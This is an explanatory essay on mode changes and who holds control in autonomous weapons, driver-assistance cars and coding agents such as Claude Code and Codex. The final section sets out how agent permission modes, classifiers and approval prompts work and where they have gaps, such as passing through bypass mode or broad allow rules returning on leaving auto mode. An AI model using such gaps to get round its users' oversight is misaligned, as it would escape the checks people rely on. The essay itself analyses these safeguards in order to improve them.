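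Establishing the mode after an attack is not much easier. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used to attack convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. According to Just Security, the drones did this without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the strike. An operator might have selected the target before the link went down, so the missing connection is compatible with both accounts, and wreckage would not show which is right.

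In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed avoiding the problem by verifying how people had used a weapon instead of what it could do. A state would keep a record of what the operator saw and did in each engagement, and would seal it so that nobody could alter it unnoticed.

The seal is a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same one. The procedure might run as follows:

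1. An operator approves an attack. The control station saves the images on the operator's screen, the command and the time.
2. The station computes the hash of this record and sends only the hash to an international body. The record itself stays secret.
3. A year later, another state complains that the attack was autonomous.
4. The accused state hands over that one record. Inspectors compute its hash again and compare it with the code they received on the day.

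If the codes match, the state has not rewritten the record since the attack. The state also never has to disclose its other engagements, which is the main attraction for a military that wants to keep its methods secret.

A match does not prove that the original record was true, because software could attack by itself and write a false approval into the file before sealing it. Faking convincing images and commands within seconds for every attack would be harder than inventing a story a year later, but a determined government could manage it. It could also make no record of an autonomous attack and deny that the weapon was its own. Numbering the records would reveal a missing one, but not one that the station never created.

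Even an accurate record would show that an operator pressed a button but reveal little about whether the operator had time to think. It also covers only the past, and a state that had kept to the treaty for years could switch its whole arsenal to autonomous mode on the first day of a war. Sealed records would therefore be most useful to governments that intend to comply and want to prove it, or to investigators looking into a single disputed attack. They would do little to stop a government from preparing to break the treaty.

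Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention since 2013 but have not decided whether to adopt a treaty. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a goal of a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over definitions. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

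The experts will have to deal with weapons that can switch between operator approval and autonomous engagement. If they define autonomous weapons by capability, their rules will cover many weapons that armies already own and use with human approval. Defining them by use would let those weapons stay in service, and verification would then depend on something like Gubrud and Altmann's records.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

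A weapon can also change mode several times in one flight. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for such changes in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The rule is not US policy, and the article reports no tests of it.

Oktenli starts with the example of a loitering munition that may attack by itself within limits set by a commander. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the target, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one input briefly improves, perhaps the position signal. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdraws it, that single good reading could be enough for the weapon to attack. Evidence that keeps crossing the threshold would make the software repeatedly grant and withdraw permission, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

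Suppose the munition scores its evidence from 0 to 100 once a second. It may attack on its own if the score is 80 or above, but needs an operator's approval if the score is lower. The fourth and fifth columns of the table show a slow-recovery rule, under which the weapon loses permission to attack on its own at the first score below 80 and regains it only after five scores in a row of 80 or above.

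| Second | Score | Mode with a single threshold | Good readings in a row since losing permission | Mode with slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | Autonomous | – | Autonomous |
| 2 | 82 | Autonomous | – | Autonomous |
| 3 | 78 | Approval | 0 | Approval |
| 4 | 81 | Autonomous | 1 | Approval |
| 5 | 79 | Approval | 0 | Approval |
| 6 | 83 | Autonomous | 1 | Approval |
| 7 | 77 | Approval | 0 | Approval |
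| 8 | 82 | Autonomous | 1 | Approval |
| 9 | 84 | Autonomous | 2 | Approval |
| 10 | 81 | Autonomous | 3 | Approval |
| 11 | 85 | Autonomous | 4 | Approval |
| 12 | 86 | Autonomous | 5 | Autonomous |

With a single threshold, the weapon changes mode six times between seconds 3 and 8. At seconds 4 and 6 it could attack based on one good reading between two bad ones, and no operator could keep track of its mode. With slow recovery, it changes mode twice. This rule delays permission by four seconds, because the evidence is good from second 8 but permission returns only at second 12.

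How long the weapon waits depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose each reading has the same chance *p* of being good, independently of the others. The average wait for *n* good readings in a row is then

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) pⁿ).

With *n* = 5, the rule makes the weapon wait an average of 62 seconds if the evidence is no better than a coin toss (*p* = 0.5), but just under six seconds if the sensors have recovered and *p* is 0.95.

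Control engineers have long used similar methods. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one, a gap known as hysteresis. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which is about business software, cites a result from control theory that switching too fast between individually stable regimes can make a system unstable. Staying in each regime long enough on average prevents this. Oktenli's rule, by contrast, is one-sided, because a minimum time in every mode would also force a weapon to keep its permission to attack after the evidence had deteriorated.

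The calculation above assumes independent readings, but an enemy who controls a jammer and knows the rule could stop jamming for exactly five seconds, so a run of good readings may not be enough. Oktenli therefore suggests that some weapons should also require confirmation from an independent sensor or new input from an operator. The right rule would vary, because a short-range defence against a massed attack could not wait as long as a munition flying near civilians.

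Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence behind it, so that it lapses if the target track, the navigation data or the version of the AI model changes before the weapon fires. Testers should test the recovery rule too, by jamming and deceiving the weapon's sensors while plotting its permissions over time. According to Oktenli, the Pentagon already requires testing against electronic attack but doesn't make the permission state a standard measurement. The directive's state transition matrix would be an obvious place to record the recovery rule.

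### Would jamming create a safe area?

If a weapon loses permission to attack when its evidence is bad, an enemy can stay safe from it by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that the enemy is jamming already. Full permission would not restore the weapon's sensors, so it would attack with less information about what it was hitting.

Oktenli proposes deciding beforehand what a weapon may still do when its evidence is poor. It could lose permission to attack but keep navigating, tracking a target or relaying data. Or it could keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree. Only the second option answers the objection, because a tank is safe from a drone that can track it but not attack it. This option would work best for targets such as radars and warships, which are distinctive and rarely surrounded by civilians.

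Intermittent jamming is a harder problem. Oktenli points out that it can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, and treats it as a reason for slow recovery, since an enemy could otherwise use it to control when a weapon may fire. But slow recovery also makes intermittent jamming better at protecting the enemy. In the example, an enemy who spoils every fifth reading prevents the weapon from ever getting five good ones in a row. The weapon loses permission at the first pulse and never regains it by itself, whereas with a single threshold it would keep permission 80% of the time.

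If the rule were relaxed so that the weapon needed only eight good readings out of the last ten, it would recover despite the pulses, but the old problem would return, with the weapon losing and regaining permission every five seconds. An operator could restore permission instead, as long as the jamming had not also cut the link. Without an operator to do this, the military has to choose between a weapon that an enemy can easily keep from attacking and one that may attack on doubtful evidence. Near civilians or friendly troops, it is clearly better for the weapon not to attack. That may not be true for a weapon defending a ship against missiles, which is a good reason to set the recovery rule separately for each weapon and mission.

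## Driver assistance and the handover between car and driver

Unlike soldiers, who train before they operate a weapon with several modes, most drivers learn a car's modes by using them. On a single journey, a car may steer itself, then return the steering to the driver while still controlling the speed. The driver has to know at each moment which of these tasks they are responsible for.

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, uses the scale to decide which crashes manufacturers must report. The definitions of Levels 1 to 5 below follow NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

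| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road continuously and step in when needed |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Be ready to take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain circumstances, with no driver on standby | Nothing, within those circumstances |
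| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The levels of driving automation make more sense as modes than as types of car, though people do talk about a "Level 2 car". A Tesla with only its cruise control on is at Level 1. It moves to Level 2 when the driver adds automatic steering and drops to Level 0 when the driver brakes.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most, because the car takes over watching the road. The change is hard to notice from the driver's seat, since the car steers and controls its speed at both levels. The level depends on who is responsible, not on how well the car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can follow a route, change lanes and park, but it is a Level 2 system because a driver must supervise it throughout.

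### How quickly can drivers take over?

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour. The car prompted them to take back control when nothing dangerous was happening. The quickest response took about two seconds and the slowest nearly 26. Participants generally took longer when they had something to read.

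In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave 32 simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. An average reaction time is a poor basis for a design because some drivers are far slower than average and a fast response may be a bad one.

In those experiments the car alerted the driver to take over, but a Level 2 car may give no warning, because the driver is supposed to have seen the problem already. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track study of 106 drivers. After half an hour of smooth automated driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers who had received reminders to supervise or an explanation of the system's limits, 21 hit the object while looking straight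 at it.

Those drivers knew which mode was active, but many seem to have expected it to do more than it could, which is also a form of mode confusion. Some may have taken a risk they would not take on a public road, especially with the bag, but the result is still a reason not to treat open eyes as proof of supervision.

### When steering cancels the steering

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the two functions that make up Tesla's Autopilot. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. On many Teslas, moving a stalk once switches on the cruise control, and moving it again adds Autosteer. Braking turns off both functions.

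Turning the steering wheel with enough force cancels only Autosteer, so the car stops steering but maintains its speed. A driver who moves over slightly for a lorry, or leans on the wheel while reaching for something, may not realise that Autosteer is off. The trainee captain on Asiana 214 made a similar mistake with the autothrottle.

NHTSA attributed 111 crashes to this kind of accidental override. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examined 55 of them in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the automated steering cut out. A driver who is slow to notice the change has very little time to correct it.

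Unlike Autosteer, rival systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane-keeping when the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. This is also an indirect mode change, and it could surprise a driver who thought that steering had switched the system off. But it is safer than staying off, because if a driver wrongly believes the car is steering, the car will soon resume doing so. NHTSA also objected that Autosteer resists when the driver turns the wheel before it gives way, which may discourage people from steering.

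### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after receiving 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles (Fortune, 2024). By 2022 it was studying 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022).

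In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, every car had recorded the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds beforehand. Nine of the cars gave no visual or audible alert about the driver's attention before the last minute, and four of those nine gave none at all. The drivers were apparently satisfying Tesla's check while paying too little attention to avoid crashing.

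The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer | 111 |

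All 14 deaths that NHTSA counted were in frontal crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 19 of those, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

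This is strong evidence that many of the drivers were not supervising. It doesn't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because there is no matching count of hazards that Autopilot or its drivers avoided. We can also learn little about FSD from the 467 crashes, because NHTSA excluded 75 others that involved a test version of it.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. The agency also argued that the name "Autopilot" encourages people to trust the car too much, while competitors tend to use words like "assist". That is plausible, but the crash data can't isolate the name's effect.

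### Tesla's reply and the 2023 recall

The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tesla has long maintained that its system is not self-driving and needs a fully attentive driver. Tesla also publishes figures in which Teslas using Autopilot travel further between crashes than Teslas driven without it. These figures mostly count crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA points out that only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag, and that Tesla may not hear about a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. Drivers also tend to use Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

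In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States, although it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. In its filing, Tesla described the problem as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The word "misuse" puts the fault with the driver, but NHTSA holds that misuse can still reveal a defect if the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

NHTSA has the better argument. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right, as airlines and the US Army had discovered long before, and a warning in the manual doesn't change that. But the driver's duty to pay attention is also real, and many of these crashes could have been avoided if the driver had been watching the road.

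The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and, in NHTSA's summary, "to reduce mode confusion". Teslarati quotes a description of its other measures, including additional checks when drivers use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways and eventual suspension for those who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall remedy in April 2024, on the same day it closed the original investigation. At least 20 cars with the update had crashed by then, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). With two million cars on the road, that number means little by itself. NHTSA's own test is more worrying, because with the cabin camera covered, the agency could find no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings.

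Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse the change, Auto Dealer Today reported. The drivers who most need a safer mode may be the least likely to choose it. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure how well the warnings work.

### Full Self-Driving and the latest crashes

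In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating FSD in 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars over traffic violations such as running red lights. That inquiry was based on 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In these cases the software itself seems to have made a mistake, but the driver was still supposed to notice and brake.

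The problem also occurs in cars from makers other than Tesla. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

Tesla has also begun removing the handover. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over in the ordinary way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards.

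Fatal crashes continue in cars that still need a driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported one death in October. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records. Both articles say "Autopilot or FSD" because the public can't always tell which one was on. Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions.

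### Off at the moment of impact

It can be hard to establish whether a car was driving itself when it crashed. In the 16 crashes with emergency and maintenance vehicles, Autopilot turned off an average of less than a second before impact. An investigator who checked only the mode at the moment of collision could find that Autopilot was off, even if it had been steering the car for the previous half-hour.

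A system might reasonably switch off when it detects a situation it can't handle, or the driver might brake at the last moment. The late cancellations therefore don't establish that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off before crashes to improve its statistics, though some people suspect it did. Tesla's published method also counts crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds beforehand.

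A log can also mislead in the other direction. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The safety board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). A log showing only that Autopilot was on would have hidden that the driver was controlling the speed.

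The US reporting order deals with late cancellation by looking back 30 seconds. For a Level 2 system, a manufacturer must report a crash if both of these hold:

- The system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.
- The crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit.

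"Engaged" even covers a failed attempt to switch the system on during the reporting window before a crash. The window is useful for finding crashes that deserve a closer look, but too wide to establish a cause. The data would include a driver who turned Autopilot off 25 seconds before a crash and then ran a red light. So "engaged" in a federal crash record does not by itself mean that the car was steering itself when it crashed.

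In May 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, asked NHTSA to shorten the window to five seconds or, preferably, to drop Level 2 reporting altogether. It argued that Level 2 features are now so common that companies have to check an enormous number of crashes, and that the regulator has other sources of information. Five seconds is also the period in UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in countries that apply it.

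NHTSA's own data are a good argument against the change. Of the 55 accidental overrides it studied in detail, 43 led to a crash within five seconds. A five-second window that starts when Autosteer cuts out could miss the other 12, about a fifth of these crashes, in which mode confusion is the main suspected cause. The UN wording might cover some of them, because it also applies when any of the system's "features" were on, and the cruise control was still running.

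NHTSA kept the 30-second window in its incident-reporting order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) explains that the window allows for the time a handover takes and for "potential mode confusion". Changing it would also make new figures harder to compare with old ones, because the window has been the same since the first order in 2021, which Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* describes. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation and will reconsider the length of the window then.

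A time window helps only if the car recorded its mode. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that many Level 2 cars have limited ability to store or transmit such data, so their makers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A company with better recording will therefore appear to have more crashes. The order also doesn't collect mileage, so its data cannot be used to rank manufacturers by safety.

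### A handover with rules

UN Regulation 157, by contrast, specifies the mode change itself. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the car as driving "instead of the driver on motorway-type roads". The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, not including the United States, according to United Nations treaty records. An amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour.

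Suppose a car is travelling at that speed while its driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. Spray from the road hides the lane markings, and the car detects that it can't keep driving itself for long. The table shows what happens with two drivers, one who responds and one who has fallen ill.

| Seconds | Driver who responds | Driver who has fallen ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car asks the driver to take over and stops the film, but keeps driving | The same |
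| 2 | The driver looks up | No response |
| 4 | The car must have made its warning stronger by now | The same |
| 7 | The driver takes the wheel, and the car checks that the driver is attentive and switches the system off | The car is still driving |
| 10 | The driver is driving | The car may now begin its fallback: it turns on the hazard lights and slows down |
| 19 | The driver is driving | The car has stopped |

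The ten seconds are a minimum. The car may not normally start the fallback sooner, though it can do so at once after a severe failure. It should also aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed in metres per second, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at that rate covers

10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

metres before it stops. At 130 kilometres per hour, *v* is about 36, so the car travels 361 metres while it waits and 163 metres while it brakes, or just over half a kilometre. When the car can see the problem coming, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before getting there.

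Ten seconds would not have been enough for the slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. But they were under no pressure, and under the regulation a late driver can still take over during the fallback. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to do this.

The rules for switching off also address the accidental override that NHTSA found in Teslas. To prevent unintentional cancellation, a steering input must exceed a threshold before it cancels the system. Once the driver has deactivated the system, the car may not automatically switch to another function that continuously controls its speed or steering, so it may not cancel the steering and leave the cruise control on. Emergency braking and similar protections stay available.

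Stopping in a traffic lane is a dangerous fallback, even with hazard lights on. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped on freeways before the fatal impacts. Neither car had a Regulation 157 system, but other traffic would have to avoid a stationary car in either case. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) reports that the amended regulation added provisions on lane changes and fallbacks. These could allow a car to reach the hard shoulder before stopping.

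Every car with the system must also carry a recorder for its mode changes. It stores the date and time of events including these:

- the system switching on or off, and whether the driver used the button, steering wheel, accelerator or brake to switch it off
- a request to take over, with the reason for it
- the start of the fallback
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a severe failure of the system or the car
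- a detected collision

For the driver who responded in the example, the recorder would contain a takeover request at second 0 and a deactivation by steering at second 7. If the car then hit a barrier at second 8, the mode at impact would be "off", but the earlier entries would show that the driver had been in control for only one second. The times are accurate only to about a second, so the regulation also requires the recorder to preserve the order of events that share a timestamp.

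The record shows who was driving, but not whether a driver who took the wheel understood the situation. Investigators would need video or other data to determine that. Few cars on the road have a Level 3 system, so there is also little crash evidence on how well these handovers work with ordinary drivers.

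## Permission modes in coding agents

A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, while a car with driver assistance has two or three. The driver changes modes with a stalk or a pedal, and a programmer can reach most of Claude Code's modes by pressing Shift+Tab.

### The six modes of Claude Code

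The modes below come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reference page for these settings.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading files, and exploratory commands that a classifier approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading files | The user approves or rejects them |
| Accept edits | Reading; editing files and seven common file commands inside the project folder | The user approves or rejects them |
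| Auto | Reading, and editing files inside the project folder | A classifier allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks or refuses |

Auto mode sounds more autonomous than accept edits mode, but it is stricter about some deletions, so the modes don't form a simple scale from cautious to bold. Accept edits mode allows seven file commands, including deletion, so the agent could delete the folder of tax records on the shared server without a prompt if the folder is inside its working folder. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the same command. By default, it is supposed to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, although it can make mistakes.

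Users can also write rules telling Claude Code to allow, deny or ask about particular commands, so two people in Manual mode may see very different numbers of prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A deny rule applies in every mode, though on a personal account an extension the user has installed can override it.

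Some actions don't get automatic approval in any mode:

- using a tool that one of the user's own ask rules covers
- using a connection to an outside service that the organisation has set to ask
- using a tool that exists to get an answer from the user
- deleting a critical folder, such as the home folder or the whole disk
- exchanging certain messages with the user's other sessions
- reading outside the project folder, if the user has restricted this

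Bypass mode still shows a prompt for most of these, while don't ask mode rejects them. In auto and bypass modes in a terminal, the prompt for deleting a critical folder expires after two minutes. Claude Code then rejects the command and lets the agent continue with other work, so an absent user doesn't lose the folder or return the next morning to find that the whole job stopped at the prompt. But users can now turn this prompt off in bypass mode with a launch setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously".

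### How Codex divides the question

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two main settings where Claude Code has one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox mode sets whether a command can only read, also write inside the project folder, or do anything. The operating system enforces the first two limits. The approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask.

The effect of each setting depends on the other. An agent that never asks for approval can't damage files in a read-only sandbox, but with full access the same policy removes the last check. In the usual combination, Codex works freely inside the project folder and asks before it writes elsewhere or uses the network.

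Codex recommends this combination only for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. For other folders it recommends read-only. The tax records are probably not under version control, so Codex would suggest the cautious setting for a folder where a mistaken deletion would be permanent. This is a clever condition because software can easily detect version control, and its presence is some evidence that people could undo a mistake.

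A third setting determines who answers the requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access with little oversight. With auto-review, a second agent approves or denies requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the boundary itself doesn't change.

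Switching Claude Code from Manual to auto replaces the user with a classifier as reviewer and also removes review for edits inside the project folder. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but users switch it on separately. Codex's arrangement is easier to reason about because each setting controls one thing. However, its reviewer never checks commands that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones, whereas Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands wherever they act.

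The names can confuse people who use both products, because a person still answers the requests in Codex's Auto preset, while a classifier answers them in Claude Code's auto mode. The ChatGPT desktop app, which also runs Codex, uses newer names, and users have to enable its less restrictive modes in the settings first. According to OpenAI's *Permission modes*, enabling a mode adds it to the menu but does not select it or change existing chats.

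Cowork, another Anthropic agent, shares a desktop app with Claude Code but has its own modes, so a programmer who moves between their tabs can't assume that a setting in one applies in the other. As of September 2026, Cowork's tab showed a mode selector only if the user's account had more than one mode available.

### What decides the starting mode

When a user starts Claude Code in a terminal, the program takes the mode from the first of these that applies:

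1. an option typed as part of the start command
2. a default mode in a settings file
3. the built-in default

Several settings files may name a mode. The organisation's file and the project's file both outrank the user's own.

A project's file is copied along with the code, and an agent working on the project might edit it, so Claude Code ignores a project file that sets the starting mode to bypass or auto. The VS Code extension, which runs Claude Code inside a code editor, never takes its starting mode from a project.

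Both companies also protect the agent's settings. Codex makes its settings folder read-only in the default sandbox. Claude Code treats its folder as a protected path, so the user must still approve writes there in accept edits mode, and the classifier must approve them in auto mode. The small text file in the shared-server example would at least be checked.

A project file can still select accept edits mode, even for a user who has chosen Manual in their own settings. That seems too permissive, because accept edits mode allows deletions inside the project and is the mode in which a user is least likely to expect a deletion.

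When Claude Code ignores "auto" in a project file, it uses the built-in default instead of the user's own setting. This was cautious while the built-in default was Manual, but the default is now auto. By the documented rules, a programmer who has chosen Manual and opens a project whose file names auto would start in auto, which is the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. The change of default seems to have reversed the rule's effect without anyone editing the rule. The consequences are limited because the classifier still reviews commands and the screen shows the mode. A model checker would find the problem in one step if given the invariant that no project file can override a user's choice of Manual with auto.

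Reopening a saved session could also put an agent in a dangerous mode. According to the handbook, though, a session resumed from the terminal does not return to bypass mode, which the user has to enable again, while a session that was in plan mode does return to it. Restoring only the cautious mode is a good rule, since a person who comes back after a week may not remember which mode they left the session in.

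### Mode changes that come with another action

In a terminal, pressing Shift+Tab cycles Claude Code from Manual to accept edits, then to plan, then back to Manual. If bypass and auto are available, they come after plan, in that order. A user who has enabled both therefore passes through bypass on the way to auto. Claude Code shows no confirmation prompt when the user enters auto.

Passing through bypass probably takes a fraction of a second, but an action that arrives in that moment would presumably run unchecked. The MD-88 captain lost altitude capture because of a gap of a tenth of a second. Swapping bypass and auto would not solve this, because users would then pass through bypass when they left auto. Removing bypass from the cycle would be better. Anthropic already does this with don't ask mode, which users can only select when they start the session. The risk is limited to people who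 enabled bypass at launch, but some of them did so to keep it in reserve, not to use it every time they change mode.

Approving a plan also changes the mode. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what to do, and the user then chooses between approving the plan and asking for changes. The first approval option depends on the session:

- Normally it approves the plan and switches to auto mode.
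- If auto is unavailable, it switches to accept edits.
- If the user enabled bypass at launch, it switches to bypass mode, which the label names in capital letters.

Another option approves the plan but keeps the user in charge of each edit. Every label names the new mode, so an attentive user should not be surprised. But a user reading a plan is judging whether it is good, which is a separate question from how closely to supervise the work. A sensible plan to tidy a server is weak evidence that the agent will recognise the one folder it should leave alone. Asking the two questions separately would take one more key press.

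Prompts for single commands can have the same effect. In Manual and accept edits modes, Claude Code may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" below a shell command. A user who picks it approves that command and also lets the classifier review every later command that needs it. The option is likely to appeal most to users who are tired of answering prompts. Claude Code leaves it out when the prompt comes from one of the user's own ask rules, because auto mode would show that prompt anyway.

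A mode can also apply to other agents. Claude Code can start subagents, copies of itself that each take on part of a job. If the main session is in accept edits, auto or bypass mode, its subagents run in that mode too, and a subagent's own settings can't make it more cautious. If a programmer had set up a reviewing subagent to ask first, it would not ask in these modes.

### What changes on entering auto mode

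Many programmers write allow rules to get fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands by June 2026. Some rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests. Others allow any command that starts with "python", which in effect lets the agent run any program it can write.

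In auto mode, a rule that broad would let commands skip the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends broad allow rules on entering auto and restores them on leaving. It suspends those that cover:

- all shell commands
- whole programming languages
- the scripts that package managers run
- starting subagents
- commands that watch for events in the background

The narrow rule for running tests stays in force. Anthropic leaves the settings file unchanged, so a user who opens it sees the suspended rules listed as if they were active.

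Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete, but suspending them is still clearly better than leaving them active. However, switching back to Manual can reduce supervision of the commands these rules allow. Suppose a programmer with the Python rule becomes uneasy about what the agent is doing and switches from auto to Manual to watch it more closely. The rule comes back into force, and the agent can run any Python program without review by either the classifier or the programmer. A short message listing the restored rules would remove most of the danger.

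The user may also change mode while the classifier is still reviewing an action, such as a deletion. If the user switches to Manual and the classifier then allows the deletion, Claude Code discards that decision and asks the user. This is right because the user's latest choice was to decide personally. A simpler program might apply the late decision and delete the file just after the user had switched to Manual. If the user switches to don't ask mode instead, Claude Code refuses the action.

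### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent, which usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Users can't change either limit.

On the shared server, the classifier might block three of the agent's proposed deletions in a row. Claude Code then prompts the user for approval. If the user approves, auto mode resumes and the classifier goes back to screening the agent's actions.

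| | Pause | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Third block in a row, or twentieth in total | User approves the action on the screen |
| Condition | The session can show a prompt | Auto mode is paused |
| Initiator | System | User, as a side effect of the approval |
| Effect | User decides | Classifier decides again |

Oktenli's rule for weapons withdraws permission after one bad reading and returns it only after several good ones. Claude Code does the reverse, leaving auto mode after three blocks in a row and resuming it after one approval. A person's approval should count for more than a sensor reading, but the person has judged only one action, and three blocks in a row suggest that something may be wrong with the whole task. Someone who approves a harmless request to list files, for example, has not approved the deletions that were blocked. It would be safer to ask whether to resume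 auto mode, or to wait for a few approvals.

When the classifier allows an action, the count of consecutive blocks resets to zero. The total number of blocks keeps growing through the session and resets only after it triggers a pause. Codex instead stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI.

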